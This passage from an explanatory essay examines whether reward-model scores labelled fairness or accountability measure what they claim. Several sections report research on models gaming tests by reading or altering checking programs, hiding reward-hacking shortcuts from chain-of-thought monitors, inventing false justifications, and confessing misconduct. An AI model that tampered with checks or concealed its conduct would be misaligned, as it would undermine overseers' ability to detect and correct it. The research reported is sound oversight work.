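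But scoring responses one at a time works here. Under the best policy, a model admits its errors every time, so there is no need for a mixture of different responses, as there was with the nurse stories. If a grader can recognise an honest admission, averaging its scores ranks policies sensibly. The grader also needs to know whether there was an error, since apologising for correct calculations wouldn't make a model more accountable.

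What such scores could measure is a virtue of the model. The bank might still ignore every complaint that its model politely acknowledged.

### Whether a model can answer for itself

The gap between the model and the bank would matter less if the model itself could be the accountable actor. This idea is worth taking seriously. Organisations can be actors under the definition Bovens uses, although they have no minds apart from those of their members. And a language model, unlike a bullet, can reply when someone asks for its reasons.

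Lechterman summarises a 2004 argument by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible. In their view, AI systems, like animals, lack the intentions that responsibility requires. But if a system does wrong, people can still sanction it by modifying or deleting it.

Modifying a system may be repair rather than a sanction. A mechanic who fixes a faulty lift hasn't held the lift to account. Sanctions work partly because people and organisations anticipate them and behave better. Sanctions can also make them compensate their victims, which a model can't do. A letter published by the University of San Diego in support of a California AI bill points out that AI has no liability insurance or bank account.

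A model's replies are also unreliable as explanations. In the loan experiment described earlier, a model rarely mentioned religion even when changing that detail reversed its decision. A forum that asked this model for its reasons would often have been misled.

Training on rewards doesn't make up for these weaknesses, though defenders could argue that it does. By the distinction Bovens draws, it is control without accountability. A reward model judges every response, and its scores change how the policy behaves, but it isn't a forum, because training has no step where the policy is questioned or has to justify its response.

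Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" on the more practical ground that it draws attention away from the people who build and run the systems. California's legislature acted on a similar concern. Its law AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. According to the copy of the law in the AGORA policy database, *California AB 316* (2025), these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault was theirs. The law therefore rules out one way of using the computer as a scapegoat, but courts must still divide responsibility among the many hands involved. Two industry groups opposed the bill as premature and likely to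 stifle innovation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

The case against treating current models as the accountable party is stronger, mainly because they can't compensate anybody and their explanations may be false. But even if Floridi and Sanders are right that a model can be accountable, that does little to support scoring accountability on individual responses. Whether anyone can question, modify or delete a model depends on who controls it, which can't be determined from a response either.

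### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows what decides such a question in practice. In that case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ruled on a dispute over an air fare.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare by filling in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page about the airline's bereavement policy, which ruled out claims made after travel.

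Moffatt paid full price for flights in both directions and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page. Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

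The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Different evidence settled each one:

| What Moffatt had to prove | What settled it |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | The airline was selling Moffatt a service |
| The information was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's reply, compared with the policy page |
| The airline was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
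| Moffatt reasonably relied on the information | Moffatt's own account, which fitted their enquiries and persistent follow-up |
| Relying on it caused a loss | The ticket prices, and the lower fare that Moffatt reported hearing from an employee by phone |

Only the second element depended mainly on the chatbot's words, and they weren't enough to settle it, because the same reply would have been correct if the airline had accepted claims after travel. A grader who saw only the conversation would probably have liked the reply, since it gave a deadline, a form and a link to further information.

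Air Canada's failure to provide evidence also counted against it. The airline relied on the terms of its contract but didn't produce them, so Rivers rejected that defence. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way before taxes and charges. A forum with these powers can put a party at a disadvantage for not answering.

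The case is limited as a precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, the tribunal isn't a court. The ruling is also better evidence about liability than about explanation, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers could rule without knowing why it made the mistake.

The quoted part of Air Canada's reply did not mention the tribunal or name anyone who would answer for mistakes. Air Canada was still accountable for the reply in Bovens's sense, because a forum could question the airline, judge it and make it pay. Moffatt could take a complaint to the tribunal because British Columbia law provided for one. A customer of the bank with the closed review office is invited in writing to appeal, but there is no one to read the appeal.

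## What one response can contribute to accountability

The wording of a single response, such as a bank's rejection letter, can make the bank easier or harder to hold to account, though it can't reopen the bank's review office. An applicant who reads that debt payments take up 45% of their income can check the figure and, if it is wrong, show an ombudsman. If they read only that the bank is "unable to help", they must first find out why.

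The letter can't create a forum, give it the power to impose consequences, or guarantee a remedy. A model that works as an agent, using software tools as well as writing text, could queue a refused application for a second review, but only if the bank has set up the queue and given the agent access to it.

### What a grader can check in the text

A grader can spot all of the features below by reading the response, but most of them help the applicant only if something outside the text is also true.

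| Feature | What the text shows | What the grader has to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Whether there is a reason, and whether it is relevant | Whether the facts are right, and whether this reason produced the decision |
| Sources | Whether the response cites any | Whether they exist and support the claim |
| Uncertainty | Whether the response gives a probability or a warning | How often answers with that level of confidence are right |
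| Admission of error | Whether the response admits a mistake | Whether there was one, unless the conversation settles it |
| Disclosure of AI | Whether the response identifies its author as an AI | Whether the organisation keeps the notice when it sends the text |
| Account of an agent's actions | What the agent claims to have done | The log of what it did |
| Person or office that decides | Whether there is a name and an address | Whether anyone there can change the decision |

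Disclosure of AI authorship needs the least checking, because a grader scoring a model's output already knows that an AI wrote it. The text alone can also be enough to confirm some errors. If a letter gives debt payments of $900 as 40% of a $2,000 income, a grader can calculate that the correct figure is 45%. But a letter with consistent figures can still be wrong if the bank recorded the wrong income.

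To score a model's stated uncertainty, a grader needs to know what happened later. If it rewarded the words alone, a model could earn the points by adding "we may be mistaken" to every letter. Suppose the model states an 80% chance that an applicant will repay. The Brier score, a standard penalty, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The penalty is 0.04 if the applicant repays and 0.64 if they default. If the true chance is 80%, the average penalty is 0.16, and stating either 60% or 100% would raise it to 0.20. Honest probabilities therefore get the lowest average penalty, even though the grader scores each response separately. The method doesn't work for refused applicants, who leave no repayment record.

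Reasons are the hardest feature to check, because no record shows which reason produced a model's decision. Researchers have to change the prompt and see whether the answer changes, as in the loan experiment where models rarely mentioned religion. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, then looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

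These rates may make the reasoning look less trustworthy than it is. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Even so, a grader reading one explanation can't tell whether it leaves out something that mattered.

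### Scoring discussion of responsibility

Verma and colleagues' Accountability score combines several of these features. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a test of 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, includes a related measure, Attribution of Responsibility, as one of its five scores.

In one dilemma, a lawyer for a property management company knows that about 80% of the surveillance cameras on an estate are broken. Burglars have injured several residents, but the lawyer could lose their job by pressing for repairs, and their family depends on the income. Each dilemma has four possible actions. For each action, annotators listed about 13 points that an answer recommending it should cover, including two or three about responsibility. Two language models judge each answer by matching it to one or more of the actions and counting how many of the listed points it covers.

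The eight models tested averaged about 63 to 64 out of 100 on responsibility, compared with 52 to 53 on whether their advice was feasible. Hao and colleagues also had people score 500 answers from GPT-5.1. The human and automated responsibility scores had a correlation of 0.785, so the automated judges were fairly good at recognising when an answer discussed somebody's duties.

However, these are the duties of the person in the dilemma, not of the AI or the company that built it. A high score also doesn't mean the advice is responsible. An answer telling the lawyer to keep quiet can earn a point by acknowledging that silence neglects the residents. The prompt instructs the model to discuss responsibility and defines the term, so the test doesn't show whether a model would raise the subject unasked.

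Hao and colleagues examined 100 answers that matched none of the four actions and found that 62 sent the user to formal channels, such as the police or the courts. They interpret this as a tendency to avoid risk and outsource responsibility. The criticism is fair in the lawyer's case, because the regulators are corrupt and the company has shut down its whistleblower channel. But where a working forum exists, telling someone how to reach it may be the most useful thing a response can do for accountability. Answers that matched no action had little effect on the results, since they made up at most 1.54% of any model's answers.

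### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model trained to give an account of its own conduct in a second output, separate from its answer to the user. In this *confession*, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, which includes how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is, and how it handles uncertainties.

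In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its first sentence "(12)" and its second "(18)", although they have 11 and 19 words. In its confession, the model then reported that the letter did not meet the requirement. A grader could verify this by counting the words.

The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer. Suppose an answer with false labels fools its grader and earns 8 points, while an honest attempt earns 5. A truthful confession adds 1 point and a false one adds nothing. A model that uses false labels then gets 9 points if it confesses and 8 if it doesn't, so it does better by confessing. If the developer deducted 4 points from the answer whenever the model confessed to a trick, the model would get only 5 points for confessing. It would still get 8 for denying the trick, which is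 also more than the 6 points for an honest attempt with a truthful confession.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of breaches that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be one in ten if the model did so in 44% of cases, and half if it did so in 8.8%. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, for example where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake.

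A confession grader could be as easy to fool as an answer grader. To test this, the researchers used a weaker model to score both outputs. The trained model learned to exploit the weak grader in its answers, which scored better while becoming less accurate. But its confessions became more honest, and eventually it confessed nearly 100% of the time when it had broken its instructions. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a grader. This may not hold for more capable models, and the experiments used relatively little computation and data.

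Confession training gets models to give an account of their behaviour by not penalising them for what they admit. This is an odd form of accountability under Bovens's definition, because that definition says the actor may face consequences. The organisation running the model can still act on a confession, for instance by reconsidering a loan decision when the model reports that it ignored part of the application. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal misconduct but do not prevent it.

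### Rewarding the appearance of answerability

If a grader sees only the text, an agent that writes "I checked your repayment history" gets the same score whether or not it did. Checking takes extra steps, so training could teach the agent to write the sentence without checking. Penalizing admissions of misconduct can similarly teach a model to stop making them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't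 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there would be 1,260, with 459 unmentioned. Hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have thought it was behaving much better.

This was a small training run and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. That supports Google's explanation that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, although two runs are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

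Penalising only a model's final output may still make its reasoning less informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in which a model could complete a task only by cheating. It could read the expected answer from the program that checked its work, or alter that program so that any answer passed. Researchers then penalised the model for mentioning either method in the explanation it gave with its answer. Such mentions also became rarer in its chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, which they did not penalise.

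Models can also learn to give false reasons. Exame reports that when Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for picking wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often invented justifications for those answers. An invented reason could be worse than none for a customer challenging a decision, because they might use their appeal to dispute something that didn't affect the result.

One defence is to teach a model to disclose such influences before training it with rewards that could lead it to hide them. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to acknowledge when it had been influenced by a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They then trained it further with rewards for following other cues to wrong answers. After this second stage, 6% of its responses exploited a cue without revealing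 it, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The first model mentioned the influence of cues 94% of the time, and the second 10%. As with confessions, the method makes misconduct easier to detect but doesn't stop it.

### Checking the account against a log

A developer can also give the grader evidence besides the model's own account. If the agent earns points for writing "I checked your repayment history" only when the bank's log shows that it opened the file, it gains no points by making the claim without checking. The score still covers a single response, but it now depends on a fact that the agent can't change by rewording it.

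The log shows that the agent opened the file, but the agent could have ignored its contents. The agent must also be unable to change the log, since an agent that can alter the program checking its work, as in the cheating experiment, might also be able to alter a log. Scores based on later outcomes, such as whether a customer repaid, avoid some of these problems but arrive too late for many decisions.

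A grader that has the log may do worse if it also reads the agent's explanation. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by a related model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it saw both the log and the full reasoning. A plausible explanation may have led the grader to overlook violations in the log. But OpenAI has not published the number of cases or explained the difference. Other researchers have also found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. A cautious developer could have one grader check the log before another reads the explanation.

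### Who answers for the scores

The people who design a score also make decisions that affect others. If a developer gives two points for naming a review office and none for explaining how to contact it, a bank's customers may get letters that name the office but don't say how to reach it. The customers would probably never learn that a scoring rule was the reason.

In the usual method, much of this power belongs to annotators. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls it *alignment discretion*, the freedom to decide which response is better when principles conflict or give no clear answer. In the paper's example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. One annotator might put accuracy first and prefer an answer that lists serious illnesses among the possible causes. Another might prefer a reassuring answer to reduce the user's anxiety. Each annotator records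 only a choice, so nobody can later tell which principle it was based on.

Judges have discretion too, but Buyl and colleagues point out that law develops through individual cases, which gives other courts time to review and correct a mistake. An annotator's choice can affect millions of conversations as soon as a developer releases the trained model. Publishing the principles only partly solves this. Anthropic described a method for training Claude in which the model used one principle from a list each time it compared responses. Someone who read the whole list still wouldn't know which principle determined a particular score.

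Buyl and colleagues also analysed two datasets of safety judgments and found that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily. Reward models trained on human preferences could closely match the annotators' priorities, but language models trained with RLHF did not necessarily do so. An auditor who approved of the annotators' choices, or even of the reward model, would therefore still have to test the language model itself.

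Scoring rules written as computer code are easier to inspect. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models turn written criteria into short Python programs. A program for medical answers could check whether the question mentions a penicillin allergy, reward alternatives to penicillin, and penalise an answer that recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning. The same text always gets the same score, and anyone with the code can find the lines that produced it.

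The researchers generated nine versions of these programs for each of three benchmarks and measured how often the programs chose the better of two responses. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 without a rubric | Qwen3-30B with written criteria | Nine versions as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 64% | 52% | 40–53% |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 90% | 76% | 67–91% |
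| HelpSteer (general helpfulness) | 79% | 62% | 58–75% |

The best version nearly matched or beat GPT-5.5 on two of the benchmarks, but a developer would need labelled examples to know which version to choose. A rule that is easy to inspect can still score quality poorly, and no version was much better than guessing on medical answers, where a wrong score could do the most harm.

Inspection revealed a mistake that would be hard to find inside a language model. One scoring program, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, set the maximum score for accuracy at 20, but the points it could award added up to only 19. Anyone who received a score from this program could point to the error and ask for a correction. Dhole and colleagues did not test whether people can easily understand the programs, and they warn that a model trained on explicit rules could learn to satisfy them without giving a better answer.

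Developers also need to justify their choice of automated judge. Hao and colleagues tried five language models as judges on 500 dilemmas. Two of the three they rejected missed points that were in the answers, and the third, GPT-5.1, gave credit for points that were not there. The two they kept gave nearly identical scores and agreed with human assessments. Because the choice of judge can change the scores, a developer who published only the rubric would leave out relevant information.

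Even a published rubric and a named judge wouldn't have revealed what went wrong in Google's training run, because the error was in which text the penalty covered. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Anthropic has made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for exposing Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, which was at least the second such incident.

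An outsider can find an error of this kind only from records of how the developer applied the scores during training or from the developer's own report. Google's disclosure allowed critics to examine the figures, and the post about Anthropic demanded better processes. Neither gave critics the power to make a company answer questions or repeat the training. To contest a score effectively, they would need a forum with that power, just as the bank's customers need one to contest a loan decision.

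## Whether a score measures what its label says

A developer could accept that no score for a single letter measures equal approval rates and still find a score labelled Fairness useful. Suppose training on it reduces the share of letters that give a stereotype as a reason, from 5% to 1%. That is an improvement, but a bank director who reads that average Fairness has risen from 7 to 9 may decide there is no need to compare approval rates. A critic can therefore make the weaker objection that such scores may be useful but have the wrong names.

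### Three checks

Social scientists have long faced this problem because they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these social science methods to computing. It treats construct validity as a matter of degree and divides it into seven aspects, three of which matter most for labelled scores.

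A measure has *content validity* if it covers all the relevant parts of what it is meant to measure. Income alone is a poor measure of socioeconomic status because it misses wealth and education, among other things, so a rich artist with a low income would score too low. Fairness is harder to cover because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach ask anyone who measures it to say which meaning they are using. They also argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that the mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

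A score has *discriminant validity* if it differs from scores with other labels. Suppose a developer writes four refusal letters, two polite and two rude, and one letter in each pair gives a stereotype as its reason. The polite letters score 8 for "Fairness" without the stereotype and 7 with it, and the rude ones score 4 and 3. Rudeness lowers the score by four points and the stereotype by one, so the score mostly measures politeness.

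Some overlap is normal because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, better answers tend to be better in several ways at once. One way to allow for this is to test whether a score predicts outcomes related to its own concept better than outcomes related to a neighbouring one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes this test and notes that it has no principled threshold for how much overlap is too much.

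AI judges are often bad at measuring the criterion they are asked to score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that they confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. In one experiment, adding an apology to an unsafe text could lead a judge to call it harmless. The overlapping bias and fairness averages in *SHARP* may mean that its judges also confused those two criteria.

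*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of acting on a score. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models with which American health-care providers chose patients for extra care. The models predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that patients who needed the most care would cost the most. But Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with similar needs, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Checking a reward model for consequential validity means training a policy on its score, then measuring the intended effect with something other than that score.

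### ArmoRM's labels

None of ArmoRM's 19 scores is labeled as fairness, but they offer a good test of whether a label can be trusted. An independent researcher audited them in 2026, first by comparing the scores with one another on 1,600 responses. Of the 171 pairs of scores, 25 had a rank correlation above 0.7. The correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.86 between safety and honesty, so a developer who gave more weight to safety would also reward most of what the honesty score rewards.

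The researcher then checked how often each score was higher for the response that people had preferred. The first test used 800 pairs from a dataset in which annotators chose either the more helpful or the less harmful response. Only the readability score was higher for the preferred response in at least 65% of the pairs. On RewardBench, where many pairs target a particular skill, 17 of the 19 scores reached that threshold.

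The last test used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The researcher picked pairs that differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on the others. These are the shares of pairs that each score ranked correctly:

| Score | General preferences (800 pairs) | Pairs that isolate the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 67% |
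| Correctness | 45% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 95% |

A label can be correct even when its figure in the first column is low. A perfect measure of verbosity would often give a higher score to the response that people liked less, because people don't always want the longer answer. When annotators are judging harm, a measure of helpfulness can also give a higher score to the response they judged more harmful, since the less harmful one may be a refusal.

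The second column supports the verbosity label well and the helpfulness label less well. In the 200 pairs that isolated helpfulness, the scores for safety and instruction following were right 71% of the time, four points more than the helpfulness score. That would be a failure of discriminant validity, but a gap this small in 200 pairs could be due to chance. The test was also fairly close to ArmoRM's training data, because the model learned these five scores from an earlier HelpSteer dataset.

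The audit itself may have mislabelled some scores, which could affect the correlations. It gives results for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but none of these is among the 19 names in the code on the model's page, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*. The five names in the table do appear there.

Auditing a Fairness score this way would require pairs of responses that differ in fairness and little else. Whoever builds these pairs would first have to decide what counts as fair.

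### "Fair" or "unfair"

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) skipped that decision when it extended its benchmark, MRMBench, to fairness. To test what information a reward model contains, MRMBench leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier to predict a label, such as "harmless", from the model's internal representation of a response.

For the extension, GPT-4o marked responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, as 1 for "fair" or 0 for "unfair". The researchers used 12,200 of these responses to train the classifiers and 1,000 to test them. For eight reward models, the classifiers matched GPT-4o's mark on 76% to 82% of the test responses. The figure for ArmoRM was 78%, although that model has no fairness score.

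The paper's description of this step names the two categories but doesn't define them. "Fair" could mean that a response contains no prejudice, or just that it seems morally acceptable. It can't mean group parity, because GPT-4o marked individual responses. If a response explains how to burgle a house, a judge could call it unfair because burglary wrongs the owner, or fair because it treats no group worse than another. A yes-or-no scheme has no option for "not applicable", which may be the best answer for much of a safety dataset.

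The classifiers could therefore be detecting harm in general. If "fair" and "harmless" coincided for 85% of the responses, a classifier that detected only harm, but did so perfectly, would be right about fairness 85% of the time, which is better than any of the eight results. Comparing the fairness marks with the dataset's own harm labels would show whether this is a problem.

Even a perfect result on this test would show only that the information is present in the reward model. A reward model that consistently gave higher scores to prejudiced responses would have to represent prejudice well, so it could also do very well on the test.

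Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used them to train language models. The reward models with higher fairness accuracy tended to produce language models that won more comparisons on fairness, with a correlation of 0.88. This is some evidence that the measure is useful. But the ten reward models came from two base models and five amounts of training data, so the ones with higher fairness accuracy may have been better at everything. The correlation for ethics was almost as high, at 0.83.

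### Training on a fairness score

Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, trained a language model on a score called fairness. They focused on prejudice in China about people's region, ethnicity and occupation, which most bias tests ignore. They had language models write between 3,000 and 4,000 prompts and responses in English, and researchers marked each as neutral or discriminatory. The fairness reward is the probability that a classifier trained on this material gives to "neutral".

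The paper's summary lists fairness, neutrality and linguistic quality as things the reward captures, but fairness and neutrality are the same number. The rest of the reward combines relevance, length, fluency, and penalties for repetition and for copying the prompt. Fairness made up a third of the total weight early in training and almost two thirds at the end.

After training Llama 3.1 with GRPO, the researchers reported that fairness rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and relevance from 0.81 to 0.84, while fluency fell from 0.88 to 0.87. All three measures share their names with parts of the reward. The researchers did not test the trained model on an outside bias benchmark or have people rate its responses, so the study shows that training raised the score but does not carry out the third check.

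Deng and Ji rely on the classifier's 99.7% accuracy on validation data, which is reassuring for responses like those it learned from. But training pushes the language model towards whatever the classifier labels neutral, which could include vague answers or prejudice in unfamiliar wording. As a simple further test, people from the affected regions could rate responses from before and after training without knowing which were which.

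### What a weighted sum hides

Even an accurate fairness score can lose its influence when a developer adds it to others. Suppose letter A refuses a loan politely and explains the applicant's debts, while letter B gives much better advice on how to reapply but suggests that people from the applicant's neighbourhood are careless with money. A grader scores them as follows, and the reward is the plain average:

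| | Helpfulness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 6 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Letter B | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |

B scores two points lower than A on fairness but three points higher on the other score, so its average is half a point higher. If w is the weight on fairness, B has the higher weighted average whenever 3(1 − w) is greater than 2w, which is true for any w below 0.6. With equal weights and the drift penalty from the nurse example (β = 0.1), that half-point lead would turn even odds between the letters into a 99.3% chance of B, and someone who watched only the average would see the model improve.

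*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* borrows a remedy from economics. A loaf of bread is worth more to a starving person than to someone with a full pantry, and the *Inada conditions* describe utility functions with this property. The paper applies a similar curve to each score before adding them up. In the version that worked best, a score r with a threshold t becomes:

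ln(r − t + 1) if r is above t, and k(r − t) if it is not

The logarithm makes further gains worth less once a score is above its threshold, and k sets how steeply the reward falls below it. If the thresholds are 5 for helpfulness and 7 for fairness, and k is 2, letter A gets ln 2 + ln 2, or 1.39. Letter B gets ln 5 for helpfulness but −2 for fairness, for a total of −0.39, so A now scores clearly higher.

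The researchers tested the method on helpfulness and harmlessness with a two-billion-parameter model, transforming only the harmlessness score. An AI judge found the resulting model more harmless than one trained on the plain sum in 75% of the comparisons that had a winner, though 55% of all comparisons were ties. On helpfulness, it won 52%. With k set to 1 instead of 2, the model became evasive and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons.

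Applying this method to fairness would also be difficult because a threshold needs a scale with a fixed meaning, and scores learned only from comparisons don't have one. Nor can the method correct a mislabeled score. If the Fairness score actually measures politeness, the transformation will make training especially sensitive to rudeness.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, change the weights instead. They had a language model rate responses from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules and calculated how scattered each rule's ratings were:

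H = −Σ p · ln p

Here p is the share of responses that received a particular rating. Each rule's weight is proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its ratings. A rule that gives 90% of responses a 1 and the rest a 0 has an entropy of 0.33. One that spreads its ratings evenly over five values has an entropy of 1.61. Between the two, the first rule gets 66% of the weight and the second 34%.

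Rules were weighted by entropy because those with scattered ratings were worse at predicting which response people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. With the entropy weights, the reward model was right 88.5% of the time on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% with equal weights.

But scattered ratings can be accurate. If a rule rated five responses 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, in the order people would rank them, it would have perfect accuracy and the highest possible entropy for five ratings. Li and colleagues offer a proof that high-entropy rules get almost no weight in ordinary training, but they assume that such rules are guessing. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, but it wouldn't affect any choice between responses. Li and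 colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice.

This could be a problem for contested values. Entropy here measures the spread of one AI judge's ratings over many responses, not disagreement between people. A judge may well give many middling ratings when it is unclear whether unequal treatment is justified, and a fairness rule would then lose weight because its cases are hard. A rule against slurs would keep its weight because most cases are easy. Chehbouni and colleagues add that AI judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, and that disagreement between people can be informative on subjective questions. Entropy could therefore also be low when people disagree.

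### Narrow labels and broad ones

Li and colleagues used a rule titled "Prevention of Discrimination", but its instruction to the judge is only that a response should not stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation. A judge who followed it literally would pass a letter that refused a loan because of a stereotype about Muslims, and would also pass a policy that refused women loans more often without giving a reason.

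A developer could name the scores after the tests instead:

| Broad label | Narrower label | What the broad label may wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Uses no stereotype as a reason | The bank approves similar people at similar rates |
| Fairness | States the same requirements for every group it mentions | The requirements themselves are justified |
| Accountability | Cites a checkable source | Somebody must answer for the decision |
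| Accountability | Names a review office that is in the bank's records | The office can and does reverse decisions |

The narrower labels do better on all three checks. "Uses no stereotype as a reason" is easier to define, and a developer can test it by adding a stereotype to a letter and changing nothing else. People can also measure whether training had its intended effect by counting the stereotypes in new responses.

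Narrow tests have drawbacks too. A model can pass a test for "cites a checkable source" by citing a real but irrelevant one. A list of narrow tests also omits any problem its writers didn't think of. A judge asked about fairness in general might notice, for example, that a letter demands humiliating personal information. And a dozen narrow scores are harder to follow than a single score with a familiar label.

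The best argument for keeping the broad name is that people can hold the score to it. Someone who sees a score labelled Fairness can object that it ignores approval rates, and the developer has to reply. If the label is "uses no stereotype as a reason", the developer can say that the score measures exactly what the label says. For the health-care models, for example, "predicted future cost" would have been an accurate label, but the same patients would have missed out on extra care if providers had kept using the number to decide who got it. Researchers found the problem by comparing the predictions with patients' health, which the models were supposed to serve.

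That argument supports keeping the word "fairness" for the goal, but it doesn't require labeling a score with that word alone. A developer could group several narrow scores under the heading Fairness, report each one separately, and list what they leave out. The bank's director would then see that 99% of letters give no stereotype as a reason and, next to that figure, that nobody has yet compared approval rates.
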